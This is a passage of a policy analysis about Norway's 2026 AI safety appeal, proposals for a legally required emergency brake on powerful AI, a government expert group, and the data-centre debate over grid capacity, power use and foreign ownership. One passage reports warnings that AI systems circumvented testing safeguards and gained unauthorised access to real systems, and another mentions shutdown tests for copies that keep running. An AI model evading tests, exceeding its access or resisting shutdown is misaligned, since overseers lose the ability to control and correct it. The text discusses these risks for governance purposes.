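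Malcolm Langford, a law professor at the University of Oslo, said the appeal was a promise to want to make rules (Eriksen, 2026, *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*). It contains no treaty, obligation or sanctions. Morten Goodwin, an AI professor at the University of Agder and a member of the Board, said the appeal had no real power, since a signature from Støre does not control what an American company develops, but he didn't rule out that such appeals could be useful in the long run. He wanted Europe to innovate more as well as regulate. Urke reported that by October he was positive about Norway taking the initiative. Goodwin was giving his own opinion, and no comment from Tennøe on the appeal has surfaced.

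The proposed institution resembles the control panel in the Board's global scenario. In the scenario, the great powers negotiate because they have lost control of their own systems, whereas in September 2026 smaller and middle-sized countries took the initiative. Neither the United States nor China had signed by the end of the month, and Støre acknowledged that international control can't succeed without them.

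Hauglid, a lawyer at the firm Wikborg Rein, thinks Støre and Stubb are on the right track because the AI Act is the wrong instrument for catastrophic risk. The Act is aimed at systems that companies make available on the market. It exempts AI intended for research and testing, even within Europe, and AI for military or national security purposes. His point about testing is strong, since the leaders behind the appeal warned that AI systems had recently circumvented testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. A requirement to test models before release would not in itself prevent accidents during the tests.

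In Hauglid's view, only treaties between states could in principle help. He thinks it unlikely that countries will agree to a disarmament treaty like those for nuclear weapons, because the size of the risk is too uncertain and they have too much to gain from leading in AI. He also expects competition to limit how much the United States and China will report to each other. Criminal penalties and liability would be natural parts of an agreement, but they would be of little use after a catastrophe.

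Hauglid proposes instead that each state commit to passing a national law whose central requirement is that anyone who experiments with the most powerful AI must have an effective, documented emergency brake. The law would also have to cover the state's own activities, including those close to defence and national security. States could show that they are willing to cooperate by accepting supervision from independent third parties, though he leaves open how outsiders could effectively supervise a potential superintelligence.

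An emergency brake is a more modest demand than disarmament, and inspectors could test some versions of it by ordering a shutdown and checking whether any copies kept running. It would offer little protection once a developer had released a model openly, because other people could run copies the developer can't stop. A Norwegian law alone would also reach few of the relevant companies, since most are American or Chinese.

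### The government's preparations at home

Urke reported on 12 October that the government had recently met experts and others in the sector to get advice on its planned AI safety strategy. It will also use the advice to follow up the international appeal.

A month later, the digitalisation ministry announced a fast-working expert group to assess what AI means for Norway's fundamental security interests (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, *Skal vurdere konsekvensen av KI for grunnleggende sikkerhetsinteresser*, 2026). The group has eight members and must deliver its recommendations by 1 March 2027 (Teige, *Norway Weighs AI Threats*, 2026). Olav Lysne, a professor at OsloMet, leads it. The government will use the advice in its new national AI strategy and in a revision of the national security strategy (Jørgenrud, *Skal forberede Norge på KI-trusler*, 2026). The extreme scenarios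 it takes seriously include biological weapons.

The group first met on 13 November, less than two months after the appeal. The government can evidently sign declarations and ask for advice quickly, but binding rules take longer, as the AI bill shows. The group's work will test the Board's argument about pace only if its advice leads to new powers, money or duties.

The Norwegian Board of Technology began its own project on advanced AI, *Scenarios for Artificial General Intelligence*, in 2025. It explores what systems that can perform most cognitive tasks at a human level could mean for Norway, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the Board's overview of its work. No separate results have surfaced. The project could fill the main gap in the superintelligence report if it examines AI that is about as capable as people and spreads over several years.

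## Data centres and digital sovereignty

Tennøe has argued more openly under his own name about data centres, where advanced AI runs, than about the EU AI Act. In his Digi article of 30 October 2026, he defended *Datasentre i Norge – vurderinger av samfunnsnytte*, a report on the public benefit of data centres that the Board had published that month with an expert group. He wrote that Norway needs data centres but lacks the tools to steer the industry towards the government's own goals. *The data centre industry* (2025), by the Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance, gives those goals as creating value, strengthening national security and safeguarding Norwegian interests.

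### How projects get grid capacity

Statnett, the state company that runs Norway's main power grid, doesn't have enough capacity for everyone applying for a new connection. It reserves capacity for projects it considers mature enough to connect, according to *Datasentre i Norge*, Teknologirådet's project page for the report. The rest wait in a queue.

A project is mature when it is ready to go ahead, for example because the developer has land, money and a realistic building plan. Tennøe wrote that data centres do well under this rule because their owners have capital and can build quickly. A technology company can pay for land and designs while it waits for power. A smelter that wants to replace coal with electricity may have to test a new process for years before its owners will invest, and by then the capacity may be gone.

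The rule gives no weight to what a project will do with the electricity. Sverre Gotaas, who chairs the Board, complained that Google, TikTok and a data centre essential for health data have the same standing in the queue, according to Digi.no's *Nesten alle datasentre eies av utlendinger* (2026). Øivind A. Nilsen, an economist in the expert group, asked whether two 100-megawatt (MW) projects should be treated equally if one creates few jobs and the other provides important AI capacity (NHH's *Foreign companies dominate data centre capacity*, 2026).

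Still, maturity is worth considering. Nilsen himself expects many projects in the queue will never go ahead, and a worthy project that nobody builds would block capacity for others. A better system would probably keep maturity as an entry requirement and then rank the projects that meet it.

The expert group assessed four kinds of public benefit that could guide such a ranking: local and national value creation, support for the energy system through surplus heat and reserve power, use of land and water, and strategic capacity and digital sovereignty for Norway. Digital sovereignty is a state's ability to control the digital infrastructure, data and services it depends on. These benefits can conflict. For example, a backup centre for the welfare administration might employ ten people and waste its heat, but still be the data centre the country needs most.

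### How much capacity and how much power

Tennøe wrote that data centres hold more than 50 per cent of Statnett's reserved capacity up to 2035. A month earlier, NRK's *Ny rapport* (Bredin and Løndal, 2026) reported a figure of about 47 per cent from the Board's draft. New reservations may explain the difference, or Tennøe may have meant the queue, where the share was 56 per cent in September. Menon Economics, in an analysis for the government, put data centres at about half of reservations and queue, according to Digi.no's *Rapport* (2026). Their share of reserved capacity has clearly grown since autumn 2025, when it was 40 per cent.

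Data centres use much less power than their grid capacity allows. They had 964 MW of connected capacity in 2026 and another 4,220 MW reserved. In August they drew 370 MW on average, or 38 per cent of their connected capacity, according to figures from the data hub Elhub in Digi.no's *Datasentrenes strømforbruk er nesten firedoblet på tre år*. If companies built every reserved project and used the same share of capacity, the industry would consume about 17 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, against roughly 3 TWh in 2025. Menon's scenarios for 2035 run from 17 to 37 TWh. Large AI centres may run closer to full capacity than today's facilities, which would raise the total.

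Øystein Eriksen Søreide, head of the technology business association Abelia, called the Board's work a scare report. Wilhelmsen and Andreassen (2026), in *Abelia og Norsk Datasenterindustri kritiserer Teknologirådet*, quoted his objection to the claim that data centres could in theory use more than half of Norway's hydropower in 2036. Søreide preferred the energy directorate NVE's forecast of 8 TWh in 2030, and pointed out that power-intensive industry already uses over 35 TWh. Tennøe replied that Søreide was turning things on their head. The Board added that in 2024 NVE had not expected data centres to reach 4 TWh before 2030, so the forecast had doubled in two years.

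Søreide is right that the hydropower figure is a poor guide to what will happen, because it depends on projects that may never go ahead. But a forecast that doubles so quickly is also weak evidence that growth will stay modest. The shortage of grid capacity is more immediate than the shortage of power, and Menon expects it to limit the industry's growth over the next few years.

### Foreign ownership and US law

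Tennøe wrote that foreign companies own 90 per cent of Norway's data centre capacity, or 90.6 per cent in the draft. NRK's headline changed this to nine out of ten data centres, which is a different claim, because Menon found that Norwegian owners are more common among small facilities. Menon also linked 94 per cent of the industry's value added in 2025 to foreign owners, but value added includes wages and taxes paid in Norway, so not all of that money leaves the country.

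Tennøe says a facility on Norwegian soil is not necessarily under Norwegian control when its owner is subject to American law. He didn't name a statute, but the best-known example is the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets US authorities use a warrant or similar order to demand data that a provider under US jurisdiction controls, even if the servers are abroad. European data protection law restricts such transfers, so the provider may face conflicting duties, and an American parent company may be more likely to obey an American court. US sanctions could also force the provider to stop serving a customer. Norwegian authorities could enter the building, but that would not enable them to run the service.

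The risk resembles the Board's scenario of company control, except that the machines are in Norway. Tennøe seems to have said little else in public about dependence on American technology. Gotaas went further and said that the large share of foreign owners challenges national security.

But who owns the building is only a rough guide to the risk. *Teknologirådets rapport gir ikke grunnlag for datasenterstopp* (Haraldsen, 2026) explains that the Board's report distinguishes between the owner of a data centre, the supplier of operating services and the company that sells services using its computing power. The last decides what the hardware is used for. A hospital that stores its records with an American cloud company may be within reach of US law even if a Norwegian owns the building. A Norwegian firm that rents floor space from an American landlord but owns its servers and keeps its own encryption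 keys is much less exposed.

The 90 per cent also includes owners that are not American. Singapore-based Bitdeer, for example, operates Tydal Data Center in Trøndelag, which is set to become Norway's largest. A better measure for Tennøe's argument would be the share of Norway's critical data and services that companies subject to US law can access or switch off, but he gave no figure for this.

### Frisch's case for abolishing the Board

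Frisch (2026) called for the Board's abolition in *Teknologirådet bør legges ned*, published four days before Tennøe's article. Stein Jacob Frisch is a partner in the PR agency Frisch AS and says he has worked closely with several data centre companies over the past eight years. This is a reason to check his figures but not to dismiss them. Gotaas may have an opposing interest, since he runs Herøya Industripark, an industrial park in Porsgrunn whose companies may compete with data centres for power. The industrial association at Herøya was already calling for stricter regulation when NRK published the draft findings.

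Frisch objected that the Board attacked the industry a week before it published the report. Reynir Jóhannesson, head of the industry association Norsk Datasenterindustri, had already complained in *Datasenterindustrien slakter Teknologirådet* (Resvoll, 2026) that the figures were out of date and the report was not yet public. Haraldsen defended the report but agreed that the debate had started on a poor basis. The criticism of the timing is fair, because for a week nobody outside the Board could check the calculations behind findings that politicians were already using to demand a halt to new data centres.

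Frisch's argument about suppliers is more substantial. He wrote that suppliers account for about 88 per cent of jobs in oil and gas and 77 per cent in traditional power-intensive industry. Data centres must replace servers and processors every three to five years and regularly rebuild their cooling and power systems, so he expects their suppliers to grow after the construction boom.

The available job figures cover the data centre industry's own staff, not the suppliers Frisch has in mind. Resvoll (2026) reports in *Datasenterboomen gir milliardinntekter* that owners and operators employed only 425 full-time equivalents in 2025. Menon put the operators' workforce that year at about 600 people, and Statistics Norway counted 677 people directly employed in the industry in 2024, as NHH reported. Testing Frisch's prediction would require knowing how many people the suppliers employ in Norway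 and how many of them would still have work once construction slowed. New processors will mostly come from abroad, so Norwegian suppliers would depend on electrical work, cooling and maintenance. Resvoll (2026) reports in *Teknologirådet* that the Board also saw little sign of many jobs in programming or AI.

Frisch's last argument was that the Board had misjudged industries before. In 2021 it thought Norway was well placed to develop a substantial hydrogen industry, and in 2022 it called batteries one of the country's most promising green industries. Tennøe didn't respond to this argument. Two optimistic reports are a small sample from a body that has existed since 1999. They also count against Frisch's claim that the Board would have opposed Norsk Hydro in 1905, since they suggest it is, if anything, too enthusiastic about new industries.

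### The 41 per cent

The sharpest disagreement is about a figure from Statistics Norway. The Board had used 2023 data to compare the value created by data centres and power-intensive industry. About two weeks after the report came out, Statistics Norway published figures for 2024. Frisch wrote that value added from data centres was 41 per cent higher than in 2023 and just below the corresponding figure for power-intensive industry. In his view, this removed the whole basis for the Board's main conclusion. Tennøe answered that other industry was still ahead, though its lead had shrunk.

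Frisch's wording suggests that total value added rose by 41 per cent, whereas Tennøe said the calculation was of value added per unit of electricity. Elhub's figures help to show which is more likely. Data centres used 1.36 TWh in 2023 and 1.97 TWh in 2024, an increase of 45 per cent. If their total value added had risen by 41 per cent, their value added per unit of electricity would have fallen by about 3 per cent, and they could have caught up with power-intensive industry only because its value added per unit fell more.

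Frisch's own comparison also suggests that the figure is for value added per unit of electricity. Power-intensive industry uses about 18 times as much electricity as data centres did in 2024, so the two could hardly have had similar total value added unless that industry earned very little from its power. The 41 per cent is therefore almost certainly an increase per unit. If so, total value added roughly doubled in a year, assuming Elhub and Statistics Norway count approximately the same data centres.

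This makes Frisch's evidence stronger than his wording suggested, but it still doesn't support his conclusion, because he himself says that data centres remained behind in 2024. The Board can no longer say that data centres create considerably less value per unit of electricity than traditional industry without adding that this was true of earlier years. Resvoll (2026) writes in *Rapport* that a separate Sintef and NTNU report also found that data centres create less value locally than power-intensive industry. The new national figure does not overturn that finding, because local value is a different measure.

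A single year can't show whether data centres will overtake other industry. Tennøe noted that value per unit of electricity varies over time, and metal prices alone can change the figure for a smelter. Frisch objected that the comparison ignores traditional industry's subsidised power and low electricity tax, and Tennøe did not answer this objection. If the state pays part of a smelter's costs, the smelter's value added overstates what society gains.

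The average also hides large differences between data centres. Sævold (2026) reported in *Nkom-rapport* that four cryptocurrency miners used about 40 per cent of the industry's electricity in 2025. Menon's figures for that year, NOK 3.2 billion in value added from 3.2 TWh, give an average of NOK 1,000 per megawatt-hour. On the extreme assumption that the miners created no value, the other centres would have averaged about NOK 1,700. A grid operator choosing between two applicants needs figures for those two projects, because the industry average could mislead it about both.

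### Two readings of 1905

Frisch wrote that foreign investors supplied 92 per cent of the capital when Norsk Hydro, which used hydropower to make fertiliser, was established in 1905. American capital later financed oil and gas. He said that data centre founders have tried hard to find Norwegian money, but it was foreign investors who saw the potential.

Tennøe accepted that foreign capital had built Norwegian industry but said that Frisch had left out the conditions attached to it. When foreign companies bought up Norwegian waterfalls, the Storting passed the "panic law" of 1906, which required permission for such purchases. The concession laws that followed included a right of reversion, under which waterfalls and power plants passed to the state without payment when a licence expired. For oil and gas, the state required Norwegian participation, transfer of expertise and the use of Norwegian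 suppliers. Part of the supplier industry that Frisch presents as a model may therefore owe its growth to conditions like those Tennøe wants.

The history supports Tennøe more than Frisch, because strict conditions did not keep foreign capital out. Hydro opened its large plant at Rjukan in 1911, after the Storting had begun to regulate. But waterfalls can't be moved, whereas a company planning a data centre can choose another country. Norway's bargaining power today depends on how much cheaper its electricity is and on what other countries demand of companies.

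### Conditions abroad and the promised ranking

Tennøe argued that other countries are already making demands. By his account, Denmark has temporarily stopped all new grid connections and decided to change its connection system, Finland is revising how it allocates capacity and has removed tax advantages, and Ireland requires new data centres to bring their own power generation. He reasoned that developers would turn to Norway if it alone made no demands.

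The three examples are better evidence for setting conditions in general than for ranking projects by public benefit. A halt to all connections affects factories as much as data centres, and a tax change makes electricity more expensive without distinguishing between projects. Ireland's requirement addresses the strain on the power system but would allow a cryptocurrency mine with its own generator.

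Norwegian politicians have moved closer to Tennøe's position. Stortinget's *Innst. 140 S (2025–2026)* records a proposal by six members of the Storting for a national licensing system with requirements for public benefit, use of waste heat, and openness about a data centre's owners and customers. Tennøe wrote that in March 2026 a majority asked the government to assess the public benefit of new data centres. Digitalisation minister Torgeir Micaelsen told NRK that the government wanted controlled growth and better regulation.

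Tennøe said the expert group would propose a mechanism for setting priorities by the end of 2026. No proposal had appeared by early December. The group will have to decide how to weigh jobs against sovereignty, and who should make that judgement. It may also have to avoid a general preference for Norwegian owners, since the EEA Agreement limits discrimination against companies from other member states. A requirement for control over critical data would probably be easier to defend. The most important decision may be whether the new criteria apply to existing reservations. If they apply only to projects still in the queue, the data centres that already hold about half of the reserved capacity will keep it, whatever their benefit to Norway.
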